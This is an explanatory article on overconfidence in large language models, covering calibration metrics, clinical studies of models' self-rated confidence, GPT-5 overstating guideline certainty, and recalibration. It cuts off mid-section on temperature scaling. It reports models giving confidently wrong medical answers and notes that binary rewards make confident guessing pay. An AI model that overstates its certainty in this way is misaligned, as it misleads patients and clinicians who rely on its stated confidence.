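# Overconfidence in large language models: calibration, clinical fine-tuning and human oversight as remedies

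## What overconfidence is and how it is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can attach a degree of confidence to their answers. A model is overconfident when that confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are right. Overconfidence matters most when the reader cannot easily check the answer, as is usually the case for a patient asking about symptoms.

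*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates overconfidence with a short consultation. A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98 out of 100 and recommends immediate surgery. When the patient then mentions watery diarrhoea about five times a day, the model switches to a urinary tract infection, with a confidence of 95. Both diagnoses are wrong. In a companion dialogue, the model keeps asking questions and settles on acute gastroenteritis, with a confidence of 90, only after learning that the patient's wife and daughter fell ill after the same lunch.

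Real models have also given wrong answers with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by frontier models from six labs, counted 167 wrong answers with a numerical confidence. Of these, 120 had a confidence above 80 and 15 had one below 50. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) had three models answer simulated patients' questions about radiology reports and rate themselves from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated itself 8 or higher on 61.5% of its answers that contained clinically significant misinformation, GPT-4o mini on 93.8% and Grok on 100%.

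Figures like these cover only the wrong answers, so they don't show which of two faults a model has. It may give right answers even higher confidence, in which case a careful reader could still tell them from the wrong ones, or it may give every answer a 9. The two faults need different repairs.

### One answer, three readings

Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give different results. Ren and colleagues measured confidence in the answer "appendicitis" in three ways, for the same three symptoms, and got 76, 67 and 60.

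The 76 comes from token probability. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. "Appendicitis" came out in three pieces with probabilities 0.3204, 0.9722 and 0.9999, and the mean of these is 0.76. Taking the mean is a choice, though. Suppose an answer has *T* tokens, and call the probability of each one, given the question and the tokens already written, *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The probability of the whole answer is then their product:

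$$P(\text{whole answer})=q_1\times q_2\times\cdots\times q_T$$

Here that product is 0.31. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a common adjustment for length, which raises the product to the power 1/*T*. With three pieces, this gives 0.68, the geometric mean of their probabilities. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first piece, "append", because a different diagnosis could still have begun there. The other two pieces only complete the spelling, but the mean counts their high probabilities as support for the diagnosis.

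Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid this problem, because the answer is one letter. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, used the probability of that letter. They left out the Claude and Gemini models because these did not offer access to token probabilities at the time.

The 67 is sample agreement, the percentage of answers that match when a model is asked the same question repeatedly. Models usually pick tokens partly at random, so answers vary from run to run. In fifteen runs, ten answers were appendicitis, three were acute gastroenteritis and two were viral gastroenteritis. Measuring agreement doesn't require access to the model's internals, but each question has to be run many times, and someone has to decide when differently worded answers agree, such as whether acute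 and viral gastroenteritis count as one diagnosis. A model can also repeat the same mistake, so agreement can be high when the answer is wrong. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 deliberately misleading clinical questions fifteen times each, changing the patient's age by a few days between runs. The four best models got only 48% to 52% right, and by this measure they were still overconfident.

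The 60 is stated confidence, the probability a model gives in words or numbers when asked how sure it is. Ordinary users see only this measure, and it depends heavily on how one asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose points. Replies in the three formats were at best weakly correlated, with rank correlations of 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but in about 27% of those cases the same model chose to pass when there was a penalty for errors.

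Overconfidence stems partly from how developers train a model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. The penalty it minimises is lowest, on average, when its probabilities match the real frequencies, so this stage favours accurate probabilities. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on example questions paired with answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and a reward based on human preferences or an automatic check makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models fresh from pretraining are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks, and that the later stages hurt calibration even as accuracy improves. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point to the incentives in reinforcement learning. If a right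 answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, however confidently the model states it, while "I don't know" earns 0.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

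$$P(\text{answer is right}\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" studied mostly image classifiers and found that the accurate networks of 2017 were far more overconfident than older, weaker ones. The paper's explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence.

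Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its average level. A model can have either property without the other.

Researchers use a reliability diagram to show calibration. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, such as 0 to 10% and 10 to 20%, and plot the accuracy in each bin against its mean confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may be based on very few of them.

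Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. With *N* answers in *M* bins, where bin *B<sub>m</sub>* holds |*B<sub>m</sub>*| of them,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfect ECE is zero. Because ECE uses the absolute value of the gap between confidence and accuracy, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Comparing the model's mean confidence with its accuracy shows the direction of the error.

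The Brier score skips the bins. It takes each answer's confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* and its outcome *y<sub>i</sub>* (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and averages the squared difference, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

It responds to calibration and discrimination together, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. Take every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and count how often the right one has the higher confidence, with half credit for ties:

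$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong completely, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

All of these measures require only a confidence score and a right-or-wrong mark for each answer, but developers seldom publish them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

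### Three models with the same accuracy

Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A reports 90% confidence every time. Model B reports 70% every time. Model C reports 90% on 60 questions and gets 54 right, and reports 40% on the other 40 and gets 16 right.

| Model | Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
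| B | 70% on all 100 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% on 60, 40% on 40 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

Model A's reliability diagram has a single point, at confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.70, so its ECE is 0.20. Each of its 70 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum, and each of its 30 wrong answers adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 25, or 0.25 per answer. The AUROC is 0.5 because the right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

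Model B's point is on the diagonal. Its Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and its answers also all have the same confidence.

Model C is right on 54 of the 60 answers it gives at 90% confidence and on 16 of the 40 it gives at 40%, so both of its points are on the diagonal. Its squared errors sum to 5.4 in the first group and 9.6 in the second, so its Brier score is 15 / 100 = 0.15. For the AUROC, pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, and the 708 ties count as half, which adds 354. The AUROC is therefore 1,650 / 2,100, or 0.79.

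Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help anyone choose which answers to check. If a clinic has time to review 40 of the 100 answers, with Model B it can only pick at random, and it will find about 12 of the 30 errors. With Model C it can review the 40 answers given at 40% confidence and find 24 errors. The answers left unreviewed are 70% right with Model B and 90% right with Model C.

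A standard way of splitting the Brier score makes the difference explicit:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is the average squared calibration error across the bins. Resolution measures how much the bins' accuracies vary around the overall accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy, and for all three models it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Poor reliability adds 0.04 to this for Model A. Model B's reliability and resolution terms are both zero. For Model C, the reliability term is zero and resolution subtracts 0.06.

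Ghosh and colleagues found much the same contrast in real measurements. On 842 factual and mathematical questions, after recalibration, stated confidence had a much lower ECE than sample agreement (0.037 against 0.070, with fifteen bins). But its resolution was half that of sample agreement (0.032 against 0.064), and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). The stated confidence had stayed close to the models' overall accuracy of 28%, rather like Model B. These were small models of an older generation, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones, but a score that stays close to overall accuracy can have a low ECE for any model.

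Training can also produce a model like Model B. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, tracked a model during training that rewarded accurate stated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not rise.

A model can also be overconfident but good at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, and this problem is easier to manage. If Model C's confidences were all ten points higher, at 100% and 50%, it would be overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10. Its AUROC would still be 0.79, and its Brier score of 0.16 would still be better than that of the perfectly calibrated Model B. A clinic that knew about the ten points could subtract them.

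Clinical users may also want to examine the answers a model is most confident in. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) does this for six models that give a probability for the option they choose. If a model is calibrated, no more than about 10% of its answers with a probability of 90% or above should be wrong. Solar Decide got 10.8% of these answers wrong (110 of 1,017). Kev 4B had a slightly lower AUROC (0.78 against 0.81) and a worse Brier score (0.173 against 0.134), but got only 3.0% wrong. However, it had only 199 answers in that range.

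### What ECE can hide

ECE depends on the bin boundaries. Suppose a model gives 81% confidence on 50 questions and gets 45 right, then gives 89% confidence on another 50 and gets 40 right. With bins ten points wide, all 100 answers share one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0 even though the model was less accurate on the questions where it was more confident. With bins five points wide, the two groups fall into separate bins, confidence and accuracy differ by nine points in each, and the ECE is 0.09.

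Ghosh and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that estimates confidence from a model's internal activity. Its ECE was 0.050 with fifteen bins, clearly worse than that of stated confidence, but 0.034 with ten, nearly level with it. An ECE reported without its binning method is therefore hard to compare with any other. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes smooth ECE, which replaces the bins with a smoothed curve, so there is no number of bins to choose.

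Pooling different kinds of question can hide errors in the same way. If half of Model B's 100 questions were on dermatology, with 45 of 50 right, and half were on preventive medicine, with 25 of 50 right, the ECE over all 100 would still be 0. Within each specialty it would be 0.20, and the preventive medicine answers would be badly overconfident.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a small pilot in which GPT-4.1 nano was overconfident in one condition and underconfident in two others. When moderate evidence for one diagnosis came with conflicting information, mean confidence was 73% and accuracy was 44%, an excess of 28 points. In two conditions with clear information, the model was always right but its confidence was 85%, a shortfall of 15 points in each. The gap nearly disappears when the three conditions are averaged. These figures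 are rough because each condition had only nine answers, but larger tests also show differences between fields. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 20 medical specialties and found that mean ECE ranged from 0.041 in the best-calibrated specialty to 0.141 in the worst.

### Three remedies and the faults they address

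In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) proposed better calibration methods, fine-tuning for the clinical domain, and human oversight of high-risk decisions as remedies for overconfidence.

Calibration methods differ in what they can improve. The simplest is recalibration, which uses questions with known answers to map a finished model's confidence scores to better-calibrated ones. It would turn Model A into Model B by replacing every 90% with 70%. It could not produce Model C, because a mapping that preserves the order of the scores does not change how they rank the answers. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the usual kinds of rescaling do not change AUROC. Better discrimination requires either a more informative signal, such as sample agreement instead of stated confidence, or confidence training, which rewards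 a model for stating its confidence accurately.

Clinical fine-tuning is further training on medical text, questions or records to improve a model's answers. If it raised Model A's right answers from 70 to 90, the model's unchanged 90% confidence would become accurate, but the AUROC would still be 0.5. Fine-tuning might also better separate the questions a model can answer correctly from those it cannot, but an ordinary fine-tuning objective is not designed to do that.

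Human oversight leaves both faults in the model and is meant to catch the errors before they reach a patient. If cases are chosen for human review by the model's confidence, the result depends on discrimination, as it did for the clinic with time for 40 reviews. It also depends on whether the reviewer notices a wrong answer that the model gave with a confidence of 95.

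## How well models judge their own answers to clinical questions

The three remedies come from a study in which Omar and colleagues tested twelve models on medical licensing questions. They took 655 from official 2023 examinations in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 rephrased each question twice, changing the style but not the clinical details, for a total of 1,965. Two physicians compared a fifth of the questions with their originals and found that the clinical meaning was unchanged.

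Every question had four options. The models had to choose one and give a confidence for all four, adding up to 100, so a model with no idea of the answer should have put 25 on each. Nine of the twelve models show the pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | −4.3 | 70.5% | 67.4% |
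| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7% | 68.5% | −3.2 | 68.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | +18.1 | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | −6.1 | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| Gemini | 59.1% | 86.5% | +27.4 | 87.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | −0.1 | 58.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33.3 | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 | 74.4% | 76.4% |

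Omar and colleagues found that seven of the twelve models were overconfident, with confidence 18 to 34 percentage points above accuracy. They present their results as a case of overconfidence, but four other models, including the three most accurate, were underconfident. GPT-4o was right 73.8% of the time with a mean confidence of 63%, while Gemini was right 59.1% of the time with a mean confidence of 86.5%. Across models and specialties, confidence in correct answers tended to fall as accuracy rose, with a correlation of −0.40.

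Qwen2-72B scores best on this measure because its mean confidence almost equalled its accuracy. But its confidence, like Model B's in the earlier example, barely differed between right answers (58.6% on average) and wrong ones (56.5%), so it could hardly be used to tell them apart.

Confidence poorly distinguished right answers from wrong ones in all twelve models. Omar and colleagues report mean confidence of 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. (A plain average of the rows in their table gives 74.4% and 72.8%, a similarly small gap.) Qwen2-7B, GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and the medically tuned Llama OpenBio were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

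The study's abstract gives the gaps as 0.6 to 5.4 points, with GPT-4o's the highest. The full table has a larger one, 5.9 points for Llama-3-70B, and a smaller one, 0.4 points for Llama OpenBio. The slip matters little, partly because a gap in points is a poor measure of discrimination. It has to stand out against the ordinary spread of the scores. If the scores for right and wrong answers each followed a bell curve, with means *μ* and standard deviations *σ*, the AUROC would be

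$$\mathrm{AUROC}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{right}}-\mu_{\text{wrong}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{right}}^2+\sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. GPT-4o's scores had standard deviations of about 16 and 14, which gives an AUROC of 0.60. Llama-3-70B's were about 24 and 22, so its larger gap gives only 0.57. Real confidence scores bunch at round numbers and do not follow bell curves, so these are rough estimates, but both are much nearer to chance than to perfect separation.

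GPT-4o's gap was statistically significant (*P* = .006), which means only that it was unlikely to be zero. Omar and colleagues write that it offers no meaningful threshold between safe and harmful decisions. The 1,965 items also contain only 655 separate questions, so they provide less evidence than 1,965 separate questions would.

Omar and colleagues did not test the remedies they proposed, which were "refining calibration methods", "domain-specific fine-tuning" and "human oversight when decisions carry high risks". They ran every model at its default settings with one prompt, and no clinician took part in the answering. They also discuss ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, but warn that combining models that all share the same fault may amplify it.

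### The average depends on the test

Naderi, Safavi-Naini and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology*, asked 48 models the 300 questions of the American College of Gastroenterology's 2022 self-assessment. The questions are behind a paywall, so they are less likely to have been in the models' training data. The models gave each answer a confidence score from 0 to 10. Several of the models also appear in Omar and colleagues' study. In the table below, the gastroenterology scores are multiplied by ten.

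| Model | Licensing questions: accuracy | Licensing questions: confidence | Gastroenterology: accuracy | Gastroenterology: confidence | Gastroenterology: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.6% | 0.604 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 86.0% | 0.600 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 71.7% | 68.5% | 70.4% | 85.4% | 0.575 |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.1% | 66.5% | 90.2% | 0.605 |
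| Llama 3 70B | 63.4% | 57.3% | 54.7% | 83.8% | 0.572 |

GPT-4o had the same accuracy in both studies, but it was underconfident by 11 points in one and overconfident by 15 in the other. The questions and prompts differed. One prompt had the model divide 100 points among four options, which may have lowered its top score. Naderi and colleagues chose their prompt because it raised accuracy, partly by having the model imitate an expert, and they concede that this may have encouraged overconfidence. The two studies can't separate these causes, but they show that whether GPT-4o is overconfident can depend on the test.

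Average confidence differed a great deal between the two tests, but in both, the models' confidence scores did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The bell-curve estimate of discrimination from Omar and colleagues' figures is between 0.51 and 0.60 for these five models, and the AUROCs that Naderi and colleagues measured are between 0.57 and 0.61.

The best AUROC among all 48 models was 0.626, for o1-mini, and seven small models fell below 0.5. Accuracy ranged from 30% to 82%, while mean confidence stayed between 8.0 and 9.6 out of 10. OpenAI's o1-preview had the lowest ECE, at 0.100, but an AUROC of only 0.576, while o1-mini had a far worse ECE of 0.257. Anyone choosing between the two on calibration alone would pick o1-preview, even though its confidence scores are less useful for deciding which answers to check.

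A model that gave every answer a confidence of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25, and only five models did better. A harder test, which Model B used, compares each model with a constant confidence equal to its own accuracy. o1-preview was right 81.6% of the time, so a constant 81.6% would have scored 0.150, better than its actual score of 0.157. For GPT-4o, the figures are 0.192 and 0.208. No model in Naderi and colleagues' table beat its own constant, so someone who knew a model's overall accuracy would have done better to use that than the model's confidence scores.

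Naderi and colleagues also gauged each question's difficulty by the percentage of human test-takers who answered it correctly. They examined the three best-calibrated and the three worst-calibrated models and found that accuracy fell as the questions got harder, while confidence stayed the same. *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence*, the version of the study published in *npj Gut and Liver* in 2026, calls this its most concerning result.

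Other examinations give similar results. Bentegeac and colleagues found that models answering American medical questions stated their confidence in multiples of five, almost always above 80, whether they were right or wrong. Token probabilities varied more and followed accuracy better. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nurse licensing examination, four models rated their own answers to 237 questions from 1 to 10. GPT-4o rated only five answers below 8, and four of them were wrong. Low scores were therefore worth checking, but they were so rare that checking every answer below 8 would have caught only 4 of GPT-4o's 71 errors, 2 of Gemini 2.0 Pro's 32 and 2 of DeepSeek V3's 35.

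### Newer models and the twenty specialties

Boie and colleagues tested a later generation of models on 2,000 questions from MedMCQA, a public collection of undergraduate-level medical questions, drawing 100 at random from each of 20 specialties. Each model first answered a question and explained its choice. It then received the question again with that answer attached, and rated how certain it was of the answer from 0 (definitely uncertain) to 100 (definitely certain).

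| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

An ECE of 0.06 is well below the gastroenterology study's best of 0.100. Some of that improvement may come from higher accuracy alone. Naderi and colleagues suggest that calibration improves across model generations because accuracy rises toward a confidence that was already high. The choice of questions also matters, since GPT-4o answered 74% of the gastroenterology questions correctly and 85.7% of those in MedMCQA, a public dataset that the models may have seen in training.

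Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-nano but had a clearly worse ECE. Gemini 2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 in accuracy, but Boie and colleagues found it overconfident. They suggest, but did not test, that companies train their models to use the 0–100 scale differently. In their results, average confidence has moved closer to accuracy. They did not report an AUROC, so it is unclear whether the newer models rank their answers any better than GPT-4o did.

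ECE also varied by specialty. It was lowest for skin, at 0.041, and highest for social and preventive medicine, at 0.141, where the models were systematically overconfident. Chance does not explain the 0.141, but it would give even a perfectly calibrated model an ECE not far below 0.041. If such a model gave 90% confidence on all 100 questions in a specialty, the number it got right would differ from 90 by two or three on average. Its ECE would therefore average about 0.024, and more if its answers fell into several bins.

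Accuracy also differed by specialty, and was highest for skin and lowest for social and preventive medicine. If confidence stays roughly level across subjects, as it did across levels of difficulty in gastroenterology, the hardest subject will show the most overconfidence. Boie and colleagues offer two other explanations, that skin diseases may be better represented in training data and that preventive medicine may have more questions whose answers depend on context or opinion. They did not control for difficulty, so these explanations remain open. In Omar and colleagues' study, GPT-4o got 84.4% right in psychiatry but 70.9% in surgery, so a single figure for "medicine" would be too low for psychiatry and too high for surgery.

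Boie and colleagues interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. That is true of a model that is always certain and right 90% of the time, but an underconfident model can have the same ECE.

### Answers written for patients

The study by Shin and colleagues, which found the high-confidence errors described earlier, tested explanations written for patients rather than multiple-choice exam answers. GPT-4o wrote ten questions that a layperson might ask about each of 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital. Three models answered all 2,000 questions twice, once with the report alone and once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance added. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers on a three-point scale, and radiologists checked a tenth of the grades.

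The models were highly confident in their wrong answers and hardly more confident in their right ones. The correlation between confidence and quality was at most 0.124. GPT-4o mini rated 84% of its answers at exactly 9, and Grok rated 69% at 10. Inaccurate or incomplete answers made up 16.1% of all GPT-4o mini's answers and the same share of those it rated 8 or higher, so trusting only its high-confidence answers would not have reduced a patient's risk.

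The most serious errors, those with clinically significant misinformation, were rare, and Grok's 100% at high confidence (8 or higher) refers to only seven answers. GPT-4o mini made 113 such errors, 106 of them at high confidence, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 26, 16 of them at high confidence. Across the three models, 129 of 146 serious errors (88.4%) were made at high confidence, although the paper's abstract gives a total of only 131 serious errors.

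Claude's confidence ratings suggest some ability to tell serious errors from other answers, which the headline percentage doesn't show. Based on the paper's error rates, Claude rated only about one answer in thirty below 8, but those answers included 10 of its 26 serious errors. Checking them would have been an efficient use of a radiologist's time, though it would have missed the other 16. Because there were so few cases, the pattern needs to be confirmed on a larger set.

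Accuracy depended heavily on what the patient asked. The models explained terminology accurately 98.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 82.3% on questions about diagnostic confidence, and GPT-4o mini's fell to 62.3%. GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a score of 9, so its scores could reflect little of this drop.

### Overstatement without a number

Most people who consult a chatbot judge its certainty from its wording, without ever asking for a confidence score, and the wording can be too strong even when the content is right. Maida, Facciorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, tested this with four guidelines on colorectal disease from the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. The guidelines label each recommendation as strong or weak and grade the evidence behind it. A weak recommendation leaves room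 for the patient's preferences and the doctor's judgement.

For each of 59 recommendations, the team wrote a short case and asked GPT-5 (version 5.2) what current guidelines advise. Three experts then judged whether the answer agreed with the guideline and whether its tone fitted the strength of the recommendation and the evidence. An answer failed the second test if, for example, it used "must" where the guideline's recommendation was weak.

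The content was right in 54 of the 59 answers, and about as often for weak recommendations (14 of 15) as for strong ones (40 of 44). The tone fitted 38 of the 44 strong recommendations but only 5 of the 15 weak ones. It also fitted in 37 of the 41 answers based on high- or moderate-quality evidence, compared with 8 of the 18 based on low-quality evidence.

GPT-5 overstated how firmly the evidence supported the advice. Maida and colleagues distinguish this from overconfidence, and they are right by the definition used so far, because most of the answers were correct. No measure based on right and wrong answers would detect the problem. A study that counted only agreement with the guidelines would have recorded a success rate of 91.5%.

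The fault was easy to reduce. When the prompt told GPT-5 to consider the strength of the recommendation and the quality of the evidence and word its answer to match, the tone fitted the recommendation in 56 of 59 cases, up from 44. GPT-5 could evidently distinguish strong recommendations from weak ones in its wording, but did not reliably do so unasked. The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the reviewers knew how strong each recommendation was and each prompt ran only once. The remedy also depends on the user knowing that guidelines grade their recommendations, which a clinician may know but few patients do.

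### How often the newest models guess

For newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, one published figure that seems to bear on overconfidence is the rate at which they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) is a benchmark of factual questions from six domains, one of them health, in which a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, calculates a "hallucination rate" from the questions that the model did not get right:

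$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, both at maximum effort. The firm then removed questions that had become too easy. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates on the revised set, both 4%.

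A lower rate means that a model more often declines a question instead of answering it wrongly, which is valuable. But the rate does not measure calibration, because it uses no confidence scores and leaves out every right answer. Suppose one model declines 10 of 100 questions and answers 80 correctly and 10 wrongly. Its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%. If it states 89% confidence in each answer, it is almost perfectly calibrated, because 89% of its answers are right. Another model declines 76 questions and answers 20 correctly and 4 wrongly. Its rate is 4 out of 80, or 5%. If it states 99% confidence in each answer, it is overconfident by 16 points, because only 83% of its answers are right.

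A model with little knowledge can also get a low hallucination rate by often declining to answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the revised set, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2, which had the highest accuracy, answered 79% of the questions correctly at its maximum setting. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 67, so it must have got about 12% wrong. Dividing that by the 21% it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57%. Even so, when it did answer, it was right about 87% of the time.

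The guessing rate reflects how often a model declines to answer, which a calibration curve does not show. When a model declines, a clinic could act on that directly by sending the question to a person. But the rate alone cannot show discrimination, which here means whether the model declines the right questions, because declining at random would also lower the rate.

### What examination questions leave out

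A multiple-choice question gives the model a list of possible answers, one of which is guaranteed to be right. Doctors usually have to draw up their own list of conditions that could explain what they have found so far, called the differential diagnosis. In a study in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 clinical cases. *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026) reports that the models were much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of possibilities open. Succi and colleagues describe models that "collapse prematurely onto single answers". A score attached to the final diagnosis may miss this kind of overconfidence, because a model can settle too early and still be right.

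Examination questions also supply the facts needed to answer them, which a patient's first message seldom does. In the consultation about stomach pain, for example, the model diagnosed appendicitis before hearing about the diarrhoea. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive that models would give the same numerical confidence for a patient outside their training context as for a textbook case, whereas a thoughtful clinician would ask for more information. When Lange and colleagues measured how often models asked an appropriate clarifying question, one did so less than 8% of the time and another never did. The rates rose to 97% and about 74% with a framework the team designed to make models seek context and express doubt, though the tests used only written cases.

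The gastroenterology study unintentionally tested how models respond to missing information. Of its 300 questions, 138 came with images, but Naderi and colleagues gave the models only the text. Every model still had a mean confidence of about 8 out of 10 or higher.

Measuring calibration and discrimination requires someone to mark each answer right or wrong, and in medicine that mark can be debatable. Naderi and colleagues note that a wrong option may be partly correct. In the radiology study, Shin and colleagues looked closely at 65 answers on which the reviewers and the AI grader had disagreed. The radiologists' agreement with one another on these answers was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.85 after they read the AI grader's reasons, and in ten cases they lowered their original scores because they had missed a serious error. These were the hardest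 cases, selected because of disagreement, so they are weak evidence about the typical answer. But a model ought to be unsure in such cases, and a confidence of 60% might be entirely reasonable whether the answer is marked right or wrong.

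## Rescaling a confidence score after training

Recalibration also depends on right-or-wrong marks, because it corrects each confidence according to how often answers with that confidence have been right before.

A clinic would first ask the model a few hundred questions with known answers and record the confidence and correctness of each response. It would then fit a map, a rule that turns each raw score into a new one closer to the observed accuracy, and apply it to the model's confidence on every new question. The clinic has to test the map on questions it didn't use for fitting, because a flexible map can fit chance patterns in the first set.

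In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) rescaled the stated confidence of eleven small open models. Shen fitted each rescaling map on 200 questions and tested it on either 1,271 other school science questions from ARC-Challenge or 617 other questions from TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

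Both methods work on the log-odds of a confidence *c*, the natural logarithm of *c* / (1 − *c*). A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a confidence of 0.95 has odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single positive number *T*, the temperature:

$$c_{\text{new}}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

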